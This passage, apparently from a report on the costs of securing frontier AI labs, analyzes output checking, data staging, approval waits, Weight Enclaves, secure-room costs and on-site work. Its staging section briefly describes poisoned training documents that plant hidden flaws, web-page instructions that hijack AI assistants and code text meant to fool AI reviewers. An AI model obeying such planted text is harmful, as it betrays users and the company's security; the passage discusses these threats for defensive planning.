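Part of such a wait is a management choice. Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024), in *Setting up output checking processes*, drew on a workshop with staff from 15 organizations. They found that response times rise toward the limit a service has promised, partly because managers find it harder to ask for more staff while they are still meeting the target. In their worked example, a service that can clear 85 percent of requests within a day and another 10 percent within three days should promise three days and aim for two. A longer promise would hide the backlog, and a growing backlog means the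 service has too few people.

Reviewers also have a reason to refuse requests, because releasing a secret is a much more serious mistake than blocking a harmless file. Arnold cites anecdotal evidence that security officers block the release of possibly unclassified data whenever they are unsure. Green and colleagues likewise warn that checkers may protect results more than necessary, and that managers find this hard to monitor because the decisions depend on judgment. Each unnecessary refusal adds another round of changes and waiting.

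Researchers cause some of the delay. In Northern Ireland's health service, the Honest Broker Service's *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026) warns that poorly presented results take up staff time that could have gone to other projects. Green and colleagues recommend training researchers, and they suggest that checkers with questions phone instead of emailing.

Reviews at a frontier developer would probably be slower than these for anything other than plain numbers. A checker of health statistics can apply fixed rules to many tables, such as a minimum number of patients behind each figure. A reviewer at an AI company would have to judge whether a graph or a paragraph reveals an insight. Only someone who understands the research can make that judgment, and most of those people have their own research to do.

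The volume of requests could also be much higher. The median OpenSAFELY project had made only two, although many projects were unfinished. An AI researcher with close colleagues on the low side might want to send them something every day, and a two-day wait each time would limit how many experiments they could run together. If the whole team works on the high side, most results never have to leave it.

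### The staging rule in the draft SL5 standard

Security on secret networks has traditionally focused mostly on stopping data from leaking out. Thiergart and colleagues are also concerned about incoming data, because it can be used to attack an AI system even if it contains no ordinary computer virus. A document planted in a training set can give the model a hidden flaw. Instructions buried in a web page can hijack an AI assistant that reads it, and malicious code can include text meant to fool an AI code reviewer.

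Their draft therefore requires all external data to pass through the staging area, which is physically separate from the company's internal systems. This covers training data, test questions, code, configuration files, images, audio and video. The company may have people review all the items that the automated tools flag or cannot process, or only a sample of them. The detailed rule limits human review to these items, although the draft's overview could be read as requiring it for all incoming data, which would be far more expensive.

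Thiergart and colleagues write that reliably detecting hostile content is an unsolved research problem, and that the best available defenses are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. If a detector can't reliably tell attacks from harmless content, the company either lets more attacks through or sets the detector to flag anything slightly odd and pays people to clear the false alarms.

For example, suppose that 500 researchers each bring in four files a day, and that a flagged file takes 20 minutes to review. If the tools flag 1 percent of the files, one full-time reviewer can handle them. If they flag 10 percent, the company needs more than eight. Reviewing flagged training data by hand would be impractical at almost any rate. If the tools flagged one document in a thousand from a collection of a billion, spending a minute on each would take about eight years of full-time work.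 The company would have to check a sample or discard every flagged document without review.

Some of this work would recur, because the draft requires a company to record which version of the detector screened which data so that it can screen the data again when detectors improve. A human reviewer may also be unable to tell whether a document is poisoned, since a skilled attacker will make it look ordinary.

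Livermore's 10 to 15 minutes are a poor guide to how long an upward transfer would take under this standard, because Livermore's service leaves the checking to the sender. The automated part of the screening might be just as fast, but a flagged file would wait in a queue like those at the data services.

### Ways to reduce the work

| Measure | Work it removes | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One-way link inward | Burning, carrying and loading discs or tapes | Screening, and everything that has to come out |
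| Pre-approved file types | Individual decisions about simple files | Judgments about code and free text |
| Bulk mirror (a local copy of a whole public collection) | The same request from many people | New releases and unusual packages |
| Synthetic test data | Some failed runs on the high side | Faults that only the real data or full scale brings out |
| Automated checking of results | One of two human checks on routine tables | Unusual results and requests for exceptions |

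A one-way link saves the most handling for files moving up to a more restricted network. Livermore's tape service also carries files in that direction, but it takes up to about four hours, and someone has to write the tape and carry it across. Engineers at the Defense Information Systems Agency often burned CDs by hand until the agency got approval for an electronic link between its unclassified and classified development systems, according to *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025). Nothing can come back over a one-way link, so the sender gets no confirmation. Arnold warns that data can go missing if the receiving machine is down, so users still have to check that everything arrived.

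Pre-approval works best for files with a fixed structure. When Platform One set out to copy its collection of about 1,300 ready-made software packages to classified networks, well-structured files were simple to move, but code was hard because it can take so many forms, Viola said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force’s Software Factory is Moving Iron Bank to Classified Levels*. This makes pre-approval less useful to AI researchers for bringing files in, since they mostly want to bring in code. It would help them more with moving results out, where a company could agree on a standard results file with a few numbers per experiment and let a program check it.

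A bulk mirror saves work because one team screens each package once for everybody. If 300 researchers need the same package and each request takes 15 minutes of someone's time, a mirror saves about 75 hours. Platform One was trying to do this for the weapons programs that had been moving code between networks themselves.

Approving the route once, rather than every delivery, also helps. The U.S. Navy says security authorization for a new system usually takes six to 12 months. Its first software pipeline for the secret level can deliver an updated version of an approved application in as little as one day. That is the Navy's own best-case figure, but even if deliveries typically took a week, that would be a large improvement.

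Synthetic data lets people find ordinary mistakes before they move to the isolated network. The Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety*, written for scientists in the department's Genesis Mission, recommends synthetic or public data for early tests of AI tools. An AI company could similarly test its code with a small, unimportant model that takes the same inputs as the protected one. This would catch a misspelled setting or a missing package, but not the faults that appear only when thousands of chips train the real model, which take the longest to fix.

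Automated checking of results is still new. The Office for National Statistics completed a 14-month project to test a tool alongside its human checkers, and the UK Data Service's *SOCRATES* planned a similar project from August 2025 to October 2026. Green and colleagues expect such a tool to replace one of the two checkers on routine statistics. The tool would help an AI company check tables of test scores, but probably not a written explanation of why an experiment worked.

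Cutting the number of approvals may help more than speeding each one up. The Department of Energy advises teams to limit how often they ask for approval, so that reviewers give each request proper attention. Where reviewers have begun to wave requests through, its remedy is to tighten permissions, which leaves fewer actions for anyone to approve. The same applies to transfers, because a reviewer who sees 200 harmless files a day will start to approve them without checking. The review then delays work without giving the company much protection.

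Many results also need to reach only a few close colleagues. Green and colleagues recommend that data services let members of the same project share screens, so they don't have to request the release of intermediate results. Some services ban screen sharing, partly because the images pass through outside software such as Microsoft Teams. An isolated company could run its own screen-sharing software between its sites, so the London team could see the physicist's or engineer's latest graph without waiting for a review.

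## How waiting slows experiments

A two-day wait for approval costs a researcher little if she needs one approval a month, and a great deal if she needs one for every experiment. A simple formula for iteration time, T, captures the difference:

T = h + r + p·w

In each iteration, the researcher spends h hours on planning, coding and reading results, and the computer takes r hours to run the experiment. A share p of her iterations needs a file transfer or someone's approval, which adds a wait of w hours.

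Iteration time matters because much machine learning research proceeds by trial and error. If a new training method makes a small model worse, the researcher needs to see how it failed before she can decide what to change in the next experiment, so she can't run the two at the same time even with extra computers.

In an illustrative project with invented values, the researcher works for two hours on each experiment, the run takes six, and one iteration in five needs an approval that takes 24 hours. Approvals raise T from 8 hours to 2 + 6 + 0.2 × 24 = 12.8 hours, so a chain of dependent experiments yields 37.5 percent fewer results in the same time. Twenty experiments take 256 hours instead of 160, a delay of four days. The researcher might well underestimate the loss, because four out of five iterations run as fast as they would without approvals.

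About half of the requests to OpenSAFELY took more than two days, so a 24-hour wait is not a pessimistic assumption. The share of one in five is more of a guess, and it could be close to zero for a team that does all its work on one isolated network. Halving either the wait or the share saves 2.4 hours, but a company may find it easier to drop half of its approvals than to make its reviewers twice as fast.

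### Working on several projects at once

Researchers usually work on something else while an experiment runs. In the example, each project needs two hours of the researcher's time in every eight, so four projects keep her fully busy. Approvals stretch the eight hours to 12.8, so she then needs about 6.4 projects to stay fully busy. Performance engineers apply the same arithmetic, called the interactive response time law, to people at computer terminals. *Evaluación y modelado del rendimiento de los sistemas informáticos* (2025), a Spanish work on computer performance, sets out the law.

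With 6.4 projects, she still gets a result every two hours. She doesn't need more computing power, because on average three projects are running at any moment, as before, and the rest are waiting for approval. But each project still advances one step every 12.8 hours. If a company needs one particular answer before it can start a large training run, progress on her other projects doesn't produce that answer any sooner.

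She could also shorten the chain by testing eight settings at once instead of one after another, but many of those runs will be unnecessary, and large batches also create queues. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026) found that 80 percent of users on the French supercomputer Jean Zay accounted for less than 10 percent of the total waiting time. The remaining users accounted for the rest, partly because they submitted jobs in bursts.

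Switching between projects also takes time, though good measurements are lacking. *Nudge* (2020), a Microsoft study of a tool that reminds programmers about overdue code reviews, suggested that faster reviews might mean fewer switches but did not test this. In *What Improves Developer Productivity at Google?* (2022), Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that shifting project priorities was among the five strongest of 39 possible influences on Google engineers' productivity. A change of plan from above is more disruptive than moving between one's own projects, so this evidence is indirect and a rough guide at best. If the researcher in the example lost 15 minutes per iteration to remembering where she had left off, she would produce about 11 percent fewer results in total.

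### Studies of delay and output

Supercomputer records offer one test of the formula, because they show when each job entered the queue, when it ran and when its owner submitted the next one. *Uncovering the Effect of System Performance on User Behavior from Traces*, by Shmueli and Feitelson, examined more than 460,000 jobs on five machines. Users reacted mainly to the total time a job took, and how much of it was queueing made little difference, which supports adding waits and run times.

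The formula treats human time as fixed, but Shmueli and Feitelson found that people took longer to come back after longer jobs. The median pause before the next job was about five minutes when the last one had taken up to five minutes, and 20 to 60 minutes when it had taken 15 to 45 minutes. On one machine, users submitted another job within 20 minutes after 72 percent of the quickest jobs, but after only 55 percent of those that took five to 15 minutes.

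In *Consecutive Job Submission Behavior at Mira Supercomputer*, Schlagkamp, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues (2016) found that users at Argonne National Laboratory paused longer before submitting another job when the previous one had spent most of its time in the queue. After small jobs, the median pause was about eight minutes if the job had spent most of its time running and 41 minutes if it had spent most of it queued. For large jobs, the medians were seven and 71 minutes. These figures do not compare jobs of equal total length, so the difference may partly reflect longer delays overall. Users may also have spent some of the pause on useful work, such as analyzing results on another machine.

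Even taken at face value, these pauses add little to the example. If researchers took an extra hour to resume work after every approval, average iteration time would rise by only 12 minutes, while the approvals themselves add 4.8 hours. The real figure could be higher, because the Mira study excluded pauses longer than eight hours and so missed everyone who came back the next day.

Cheng and colleagues surveyed 2,139 Google engineers twice and compared changes in their self-rated productivity with changes in their work records. When an engineer's slowest builds, which turn code into a runnable program, took twice as long, self-rated productivity fell by about 2 percent. The measured wait for code review had no detectable effect, although engineers who complained about slow reviews felt less productive.

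This is roughly what one would expect if engineers work on something else while a colleague reads their code. Their own output would not drop, and a survey about personal productivity would not detect that a project finished later. Google's reviews are also fast. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites a median of less than four hours between submission and acceptance there, so the result doesn't show that engineers could wait a day or more without becoming less productive.

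Very short delays seem to do more harm than the formula predicts. In a blind experiment summarized in DX's *Build times and developer productivity*, Google gave 15 percent of its developers faster build machines, which saved the median developer only a few seconds per build. Their work didn't change for two months, but in the third they began to finish small and medium changes 14 percent faster in wall-clock time, and the improvement lasted through a two-month extension. Saving a few seconds per build can't directly produce a gain that large, so it presumably came from developers staying on task. The researchers tracked many outcomes, so the exact size of this gain is somewhat uncertain.

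Researchers had hoped to find a waiting time below which developers stay on task, but they found that every reduction helped a little, with no such threshold. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers working with AI spent about 4 percent of their time waiting for its output, and one told Becker and colleagues that he spent those waits on Twitter.

The Google researchers also found that developers chose what to do during a build based on how long they expected it to take, and their estimates were often wrong. An isolated company could tell people when to expect an answer to each approval request, which would take almost no effort. A researcher who knows that a review will take until tomorrow can start something substantial instead of repeatedly checking her inbox.

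Longer waits were normal in the 1960s, when many programmers handed in their programs and collected the results hours later. Sackman, Erikson and Grant found in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* that programmers debugged faster with direct access to the computer, though the differences between individuals were striking. Lampson objected in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* that the researchers had not considered what their numbers meant.

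Later results were mixed. In an experiment with 415 Air Force cadets, reported in *Real-World Experimentation Comparing Time-Sharing and Batch Processing in Teaching Computer Science* (Sackman, 1973), those who had to wait for results used slightly fewer working hours than those with direct access, although the cadets preferred direct access. People probably check their work more carefully when a mistake will delay them by an afternoon. A long wait can therefore either reduce or increase the human time per experiment, and the formula's fixed value is a reasonable compromise for waits of several hours.

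### Stricter rules inside the Weight Enclaves

Under the draft SL5 standard, how much waiting slows a researcher depends heavily on where her code runs. Thiergart and colleagues allow only tested and signed code inside a Weight Enclave, so she can't type a command there, read the output and then type the next one. She can work this way on the rest of the isolated network, but unreviewed experiments must stay in confined machines with limited privileges.

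The stricter rules cover any work that needs direct access to a protected model's weights, including training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular purpose) and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations. Researchers can write code, analyze results and experiment on lower-risk models outside the enclave where the protected model runs. They can also send the protected model questions from elsewhere on the network, through an interface, without getting new code signed each time.

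The draft does not say how long testing and signing should take. Ordinary code review suggests a wide range, from a few hours at Google to the four to seven days that many research software engineers wait for a first response, according to *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025). Enclave code would need stricter checks because the testing has to be adequate against state-backed attackers.

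The table applies the formula to three kinds of work. All the inputs are invented, including a fairly optimistic four-hour wait for interpretability code.

| Work | Human time (h) | Run time (r) | Share that waits (p) | Wait (w) | Iteration time | Fewer results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick tests on small models, outside the enclaves | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 2% | 24 hours | 1 hour → 1.5 hours | 32% |
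| Interpretability on a protected model | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 100% | 4 hours | 1.5 hours → 5.5 hours | 73% |
| Large training run | 10 hours | 500 hours | 100% | 24 hours | 510 hours → 534 hours | 4% |

A day's wait for approval barely slows a three-week training run, but it slows quick experiments far more, even if only one in 50 needs approval.

Waiting would probably hurt interpretability researchers most. They often look at one part of a model, see something odd and immediately want to look at another part. ACM Queue calls software development a creative process and weighs its costs differently from those of other stages of software production. Testing and signing every version makes sense for a finished program that will run unchanged for months, but an interpretability researcher may want to use a program only once.

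A company could sign a general analysis tool once and let researchers change its settings freely, for example to choose which layer of the model to examine, but more flexible tools are harder to approve. Thiergart and colleagues worry that someone could combine small, individually harmless operations to smuggle out data, and they want the hardware or software to prevent this. They suggest, among other things, allowing only operations in an approved sequence, which would remove much of the flexibility. They leave open whether such controls are feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability. Researchers could do much of their early exploration on a smaller model outside the enclave, though it may lack the behavior they want to study.

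AI could lengthen the queue for signatures, because programmers who use it produce more code to check. He et al. note that researchers have barely begun to evaluate automated reviewers, so a Weight Enclave could hardly rely on them alone. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that human reviewers are more likely to miss defects under time pressure, so hurrying them is risky too.

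Some of the delay is easier to remove. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) cites a finding that 29 to 63 percent of a code review's life is spent waiting for someone to merge the change after reviewers have accepted it. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022), based on 569,914 reviews, recommends merging automatically on acceptance. An isolated company could likewise have its system sign enclave code as soon as the last required person approves it.

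### Idle accelerators

Waiting also wastes computing power when a run fails and nobody with the right authorization is there to restart it. AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train models, cost their owner nearly as much when idle as when busy. The cost of a stoppage is the number of idle accelerators multiplied by the length of the stoppage in hours and the price of an accelerator-hour.

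If a run on 10,000 accelerators fails at 11 p.m. and two authorized people arrive at 9:30 the next morning, the company loses 105,000 accelerator-hours. That costs $105,000 for every dollar of the price per accelerator-hour, which varies with the chip and the contract.

Keeping two authorized people on site overnight would take 21 staff hours a night. If a run failed on only one night in 30, the company would pay for 630 staff hours to save 105,000 accelerator-hours. The night shift would be worthwhile unless a staff hour cost more than about 170 times as much as an accelerator-hour. For a run on 100 accelerators, the break-even ratio is under two, so the company should leave a failed run of that size until morning.

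Small jobs waste little computing time because scheduling software can give their accelerators to the next job in the queue. This also works inside a Weight Enclave if the company keeps signed jobs ready to run.

A company can also approve the restart in advance. Training programs regularly save their progress, so a signed recovery program could replace a broken machine and continue from the last saved point with nobody in the building. Thiergart and colleagues let each company choose which actions need two people's approval, with emphasis on those that involve protected models, so such an exception seems possible. An automatic restart won't help if the fault is in the code, because someone has to fix it and the new version needs testing and signing before the run can continue.

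## Working only on site

An isolated network has no remote login, because a link to a researcher's home would break the air gap. Ordinary office rules require people to come in on certain days, but most still let them log in at night. An isolated company loses the work its researchers would have done remotely in the evening, at weekends and while traveling.

### What a guarded room rules out

Half an hour of remote work in the evening can give a researcher an extra result each day. Suppose each experiment runs for six hours and she needs half an hour to read the result and set up the next one. If she starts a run at 9 a.m., she has a result at 3 p.m. and starts a second run at 3:30, which finishes at 9:30 p.m. With remote access, she can start a third run at 10, which finishes overnight. Without it, she can't read the second result until she arrives the next day, so she gets two results a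 day instead of three. The loss depends heavily on how long each run takes. A 14-hour run that starts at 6 p.m. finishes at 8 a.m., so she loses nothing by going home.

People who work in secure rooms have to leave their phones outside. The US Department of Defense's building rules for these rooms, *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), include cabinets for personal electronics. Parents need a desk number that the school can call if their child falls ill, and anyone expecting a message has to keep walking out to check.

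Device rules are a more serious problem for some employees. *Federal Real Property* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, describes visits to 22 SCIFs at nine facilities. All nine facilities had doors that took more than five pounds of force to open, the limit in federal accessibility standards. Hearing aids, insulin pumps and glucose monitors are electronic devices, and agencies have had trouble evaluating them because SCIFs differ and the technology keeps changing. A company that bans wireless devices would need a quick way to approve medical ones, or it would lose employees it wants to keep.

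Travel cuts off a researcher's access unless the company has a secure site at the destination that is linked to the network. Someone who spends four weeks a year at conferences and on visits would lose access to her experiments for about 8 percent of the working year. With remote access, she would still work on them for only part of that time, but she could keep runs going from a hotel.

Opening hours depend partly on the type of room. Training slides from NAVFAC (2022), the US Navy's construction command, describe three types: closed storage, where staff must lock documents and hard drives in approved containers when not using them; open storage, where material can stay out; and continuous operation, where staff are present around the clock. A frontier developer would probably want continuous operation for at least some rooms, because training runs go on overnight, but it would have to pay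 for the extra shifts.

The draft standard's rule that two authorized people must always be present can also force a researcher to leave early. If six fully authorized people share a room and each wants to stay late one evening in five, then on about a third of the evenings when a given researcher wants to stay, nobody else will. In a room of 30, someone else would almost always want to stay too, so the rule is much less of a burden in large shared rooms than in small ones.

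Few people have tried to quantify these effects. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who proposed that outside auditors examine AI models in SCIFs, asked whether leaving the comfort of home would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 percent, by a factor of two or by a factor of ten, but left the question for later work. They also suggested a milder measure, a locked-down laptop that can only connect to the company's research system. This would allow auditors to work from home but give up the air gap.

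### The price of a secure seat

The most detailed official cost model, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance*, dates from 2012. It starts with the price of an ordinary office and adds one percentage for extra construction and another for security during the project, including people who watch the builders. The percentages depend on the size of the room, the level of threat and the need for shielding against stray radio signals.

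The first column of figures below uses the Corps's sample room, which has 7,500 square feet and a low or medium threat category. The second applies the same model to a building closer to the draft SL5 standard, with more than 50,000 square feet, full shielding and the highest threat category. Both use the same base price, although a larger building would probably cost less per square foot.

| Cost per square foot, 2012 prices | Sample room | Large shielded facility |
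|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office | $252 | $252 |
| Extra construction | $202 | $353 |
| Security during the project | $227 | $328 |
| Total | $681 | $934 |

A secure room can cost about two and a half to four times as much as an ordinary office. Shielding affects the construction cost most. Guarding the project costs about as much as the extra building work, and a company could easily leave the guarding out of its first budget.

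Building prices have risen since 2012, but recent private estimates are in a similar range. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives about $500 per square foot for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives $350 to $1,000. These estimates may not cover the same items as the Corps's model.

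If each researcher needs 150 square feet, including a share of corridors and meeting rooms, and space costs $500 to $1,000 per square foot to build, a seat costs $75,000 to $150,000. Spread over ten years, that is $7,500 to $15,000 a year, which is small next to the pay of a frontier AI researcher. A company can afford the rooms but will find it harder to get them built in time.

### Lead times and the shortage of seats

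A newly built government SCIF isn't ready for use until an official accredits it, after design reviews, inspections and tests. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* describes creating a classified facility as a multiyear effort for small companies and universities.

An official average for accreditation time is hard to find. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), proposed by Representative Tony Gonzales, would have required the Secretary of Defense to report one and to list every request pending for more than 30 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6326* (2025) points to some causes of delay. Reviewers examine a construction security plan and then technical drawings at 30, 60 and 90 percent completion. The bill calls for a plan to carry out security reviews, building work and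 computer installation in parallel, and to reuse standard designs.

The government has more than 10,000 SCIFs, according to GAO, but its central list of them is incomplete, so agencies can't easily find rooms to share. Companies have an even harder time finding one. The Federation of American Scientists cites a survey of more than 800 companies in which 44 percent ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. In September 2026 the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, announced a plan to build about 50 mobile SCIFs and place them around the country for companies to use.

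The draft SL5 standard lets an AI developer certify its own rooms, so it could avoid waiting for a government official, but it would still have to design and build them. If it later wanted to handle government secrets in the same rooms, it would need official accreditation, and it might struggle to prove that nobody had tampered with the building during construction. A company that protects only against lesser threats could build something simpler. The US military requires a SCIF only for compartmented intelligence, not for other secret or top secret material.

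Rapid growth makes the lead time a bigger problem. A developer with 1,000 researchers that grows by 50 percent a year will have 2,250 two years later. If secure rooms take two years to build, it has to start building for 2,250 people while it employs 1,000. If it builds for only 1,500, a third of its researchers will have no seat. They could work in shifts, but then colleagues on different shifts would rarely meet. Starting early does less harm, since a secure room that isn't needed yet can serve as an office.

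### When the pandemic emptied the buildings

In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic kept people out of secure rooms. The Intelligence and National Security Foundation's *The Future of the IC Workforce* (2021) describes how quarantine rules, occupancy limits and social distancing pushed US intelligence agencies into remote work, which their culture had resisted. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, used staggered shifts and flexible schedules to keep people apart. The nuclear weapons laboratories kept essential staff on site and sent many others home.

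People at home could not open classified files, so they did work that did not require them. Some welcomed this. According to USGIF's *Reimagining Unclassified Work*, many organizations that produce intelligence from maps and satellite images had wanted for decades to do more of that work at the unclassified level. They found that doing so let them draw on a wider range of outside collaborators.

Before the pandemic, Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues at RAND studied how intelligence staff could work from unclassified facilities. Their report, *Moving to the Unclassified* (2018), recommended clear rules on what people may handle there, so that nobody puts classified information on an ordinary computer by mistake, and better ways for managers to judge the performance of employees they don't see. MITRE's *The Future of the IC Workplace* (2021) drew on that study to argue that agencies should not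 go back to working only in SCIFs, because the pandemic would not be the last emergency. A retired analyst with more than 35 years in the profession, most of them in windowless vaults, made a similar case in The Cipher Brief's *The US Intelligence Community's Complicated Relationship with Telework*.

These accounts come mainly from people who wanted more remote work, and they do not measure how much output the agencies lost. The comparison with AI research is also imperfect, because an intelligence analyst can often replace a secret source with a newspaper or a commercial satellite photograph, while an AI researcher has no public substitute for her company's unreleased model. Under strict protection of algorithmic insights, even her notes on the model would have to stay in the building.

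Still, part of a researcher's job involves no secrets. She reads public papers, interviews job candidates, prepares talks and reviews articles for journals. If this work takes a fifth of her time and the company lets her save it up, she could do it at home one day a week. The company would need rules like those Weinbaum and colleagues recommend, since someone who has spent four days on a secret method may easily mention it in a review on the fifth. This arrangement would also give the company a plan for the next time its buildings close. Without such a plan, an isolated developer would have to stop most of its research, except what its AI systems could continue alone.

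### Distance and the Census Bureau's secure rooms

The closest comparison that has been measured comes from economics. The US Census Bureau holds confidential records on individual companies and workers, and for most of the past three decades researchers could use them only in person, at the bureau's headquarters or in a guarded room elsewhere. Each room has controlled doors, security cameras and a Census employee on site. The data are not stored in the room. Researchers use a terminal to run their analyses on the bureau's computers, much as an AI researcher in a secure office would use a distant data center.

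The bureau and its partners opened 31 of these rooms, known as research data centers, between 1994 and 2019. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) compared economists whose universities gained a center with similar economists at universities that did not. A new center changed little about the security rules. Researchers still needed vetting and an approved project, and staff still reviewed their results before release. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of having to travel.

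The burden of distance was large. When a center opened at an economist's own institution, use of the confidential data rose by 116 to 118 percent of the sample average. Before then, economists could have traveled to another city or found a co-author with access, but many evidently did neither. The effect was stronger the closer an economist was to a center. Even among universities that ran a center jointly, the effect was strongest on the campus that housed it. Distance was also a heavier burden for researchers who had less money or came from less prestigious institutions.

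Economists with a center at their institution also published about 18 percent more in top journals. This is weaker evidence about the effect of secure rooms, because much of the gain went to people who never used the data themselves but learned from colleagues who did.

The result applies only partly to a frontier developer's own staff. An economist who dislikes the trip can choose another dataset, and few papers use the Census data. An AI researcher whose whole job is on the isolated network will come in because she is paid to. But outside auditors, academic partners and employees with several possible projects can choose between protected and unprotected work, and a developer should expect some of them to choose the work that is easier to reach.

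This is most likely to happen with Weight Enclaves. Each occupies a single facility, so an interpretability researcher in another city may settle for a less protected model that she can study from her own desk. Nobody would record this as a delay, and the company might notice only that few people were studying its most important model. If work inside an enclave must be done on site, Nagaraj and Tranchero's results suggest putting the enclave near the people who need it or moving them closer.

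Some northern European countries let researchers reach confidential data remotely, through encrypted connections or devices that check users' biometrics. The Census Bureau began offering remote access to some researchers in 2019 and extended it during the pandemic. An air gap rules out remote access, but several linked offices can provide some of the same benefit.

### Office rules and resignations

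The best experiment on office attendance took place at Trip.com, a large Chinese travel company. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, followed 1,612 employees in engineering, marketing, finance and other graduate jobs. For six months in 2021 and 2022, those with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the rest came in all five days.

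The resignation rate was a third lower in the hybrid group (4.8 percent) than in the office group (7.2 percent). The reduction was concentrated among women, non-managers and people with long commutes. The groups did not differ in performance reviews or promotions over the next two years, and programmers in both groups wrote similar amounts of code. Before the trial, managers expected hybrid work to reduce productivity by 2.6 percent on average. Afterward, they thought it had increased productivity by 1 percent.

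An isolated company would be making the opposite change. If the effect were the same in reverse, moving 1,000 people from hybrid work to five office days would lead to about 24 extra resignations in six months. This estimate may be too low, because people tend to resent losing a benefit more than they enjoyed getting it, and staff at Trip.com could still use their phones. But researchers who care a great deal about working on the best models may put up with more than employees of a travel company.

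Some studies of return-to-office orders have measured staff losses. Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright (2024), in *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution*, used résumé data to compare Microsoft, Apple and SpaceX with similar companies. After the orders, the share of senior employees fell by about 15 percentage points at SpaceX, which required full attendance, and by about five at Microsoft and four at Apple, which still allowed some work from home. Many of those who left went to large competitors. In *Return to Office Mandates and Brain Drain* (2024), Ding, Jin and colleagues tracked LinkedIn profiles at 54 large technology and finance companies and found that turnover rose by an average of 14 percent after the orders. The rise was larger among women and senior staff, and the companies took longer to fill vacancies.

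These studies are weaker evidence than the trial, because each company chose when to issue its order. A company may call people back because it is in trouble or because it hopes some of them will quit, and technology companies were also laying people off at the time. The SpaceX figure comes from one unusual company. But both studies suggest that senior people leave first, and they are the hardest to replace in AI research.

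Economists have also estimated how much pay people would give up to work remotely. *Alternative Work Arrangements* (Mas and Pallais, 2017), a field experiment with applicants for call-center jobs, found that the average applicant would accept 8 percent less pay for the option to work from home. *Home Sweet Home* (Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, 2025) studied technology workers who had chosen between real job offers and estimated that they would accept about 25 percent less for a partly or fully remote job. These workers are much more like AI researchers than the call-center applicants are. Neither estimate covers giving up a phone or evening access, and people who care most about remote work would probably not apply to an isolated company.

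The largest recent return to the office provides little evidence about the effects of working only on site. On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to end remote work and bring employees back full time, with some exemptions. Within days the government offered staff several months' pay to resign, and mass dismissals followed, so nobody can cleanly separate the people who left over the office rule from the rest. More than half of federal civilian employees, including most of those who worked in SCIFs, already had jobs that kept them fully on site. The order did show that a rule can take effect before there is enough space to carry it out, since some agencies did not have enough desks for everyone. An isolated company could not add secure desks as quickly as an ordinary office can borrow tables from another floor.

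### What teams gain from sharing a building

Working on site has benefits, especially for newcomers. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied software engineers at a Fortune 500 company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Some teams sat together in one building, and others were split between the two. While the offices were open, engineers who shared a building with all their teammates received 22 percent more written comments on their code than engineers on split teams. When everyone began working from home during the pandemic, most of that advantage disappeared, which suggests that it came from sitting together rather than from another difference between the teams.

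Engineers who sat near their teammates exchanged more feedback but wrote less code, especially the senior ones, who did much of the teaching. Sitting together held back pay raises in the short run but increased them later, as one would expect if people were learning. A single distant teammate also reduced the feedback among those who still sat together.

Experienced workers can also be less productive at home. *Work from Home and Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2023) examined more than 10,000 professionals at an Asian IT services company before and during the pandemic. After moving home, these employees worked longer hours and produced slightly less, so output per hour fell by 8 to 19 percent. They also spent more time in meetings. Their remote work was unplanned and full-time, so this finding does not contradict the result at Trip.com, where people spent three days a week in the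 office.

A secure site would bring every member of a team into the same building every day, which should help junior researchers most. But the engineers in Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais's study were free to talk to whoever sat nearby. A team split between a Weight Enclave and an ordinary office would be more like the study's teams in two buildings, as would a team with one member who has to work outside until they pass the company's vetting.

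Many AI companies already expect people in the office, which reduces the added burden of isolation. In 2025 OpenAI's job advertisements described three office days a week, and Anthropic's asked staff to be in an office at least a quarter of the time. That year Sergey Brin, a cofounder of Google, urged employees working on its Gemini models to come in at least every weekday. Isolation adds no office days for someone who already comes in every weekday, so most of the evidence on resignations and remote pay hardly applies to her. Someone who comes in a quarter of the time would face a far bigger change than the one Trip.com tested.

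Even people who are in the office every weekday would lose some access. A researcher who spends 50 hours a week there and sleeps eight hours a night is awake outside the office for another 62 hours. She probably works for only a few of those hours, but they tend to be when a run has just finished or failed.

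## Dividing research into compartments

Many secret programs add compartmentalization to an air gap, so that a spy in one part can't easily steal the rest. An air gap alone doesn't stop colleagues from discussing their work, but compartmentalization can, and then they learn little from each other even if they share a building. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted strongly agreed that protecting algorithmic insights requires compartmentalization, though they disagreed about many other measures.

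Compartments reduce output in several ways. Two teams may solve the same problem without knowing it. Nobody may see the whole of a fault if the relevant facts are split between compartments. Researchers may never combine ideas that would work well together, and people who don't know what their work is for can't tell which parts of it matter. These losses can go unnoticed, unlike the time a researcher spends waiting for a file check.

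### Groves's rule and Oppenheimer's exception

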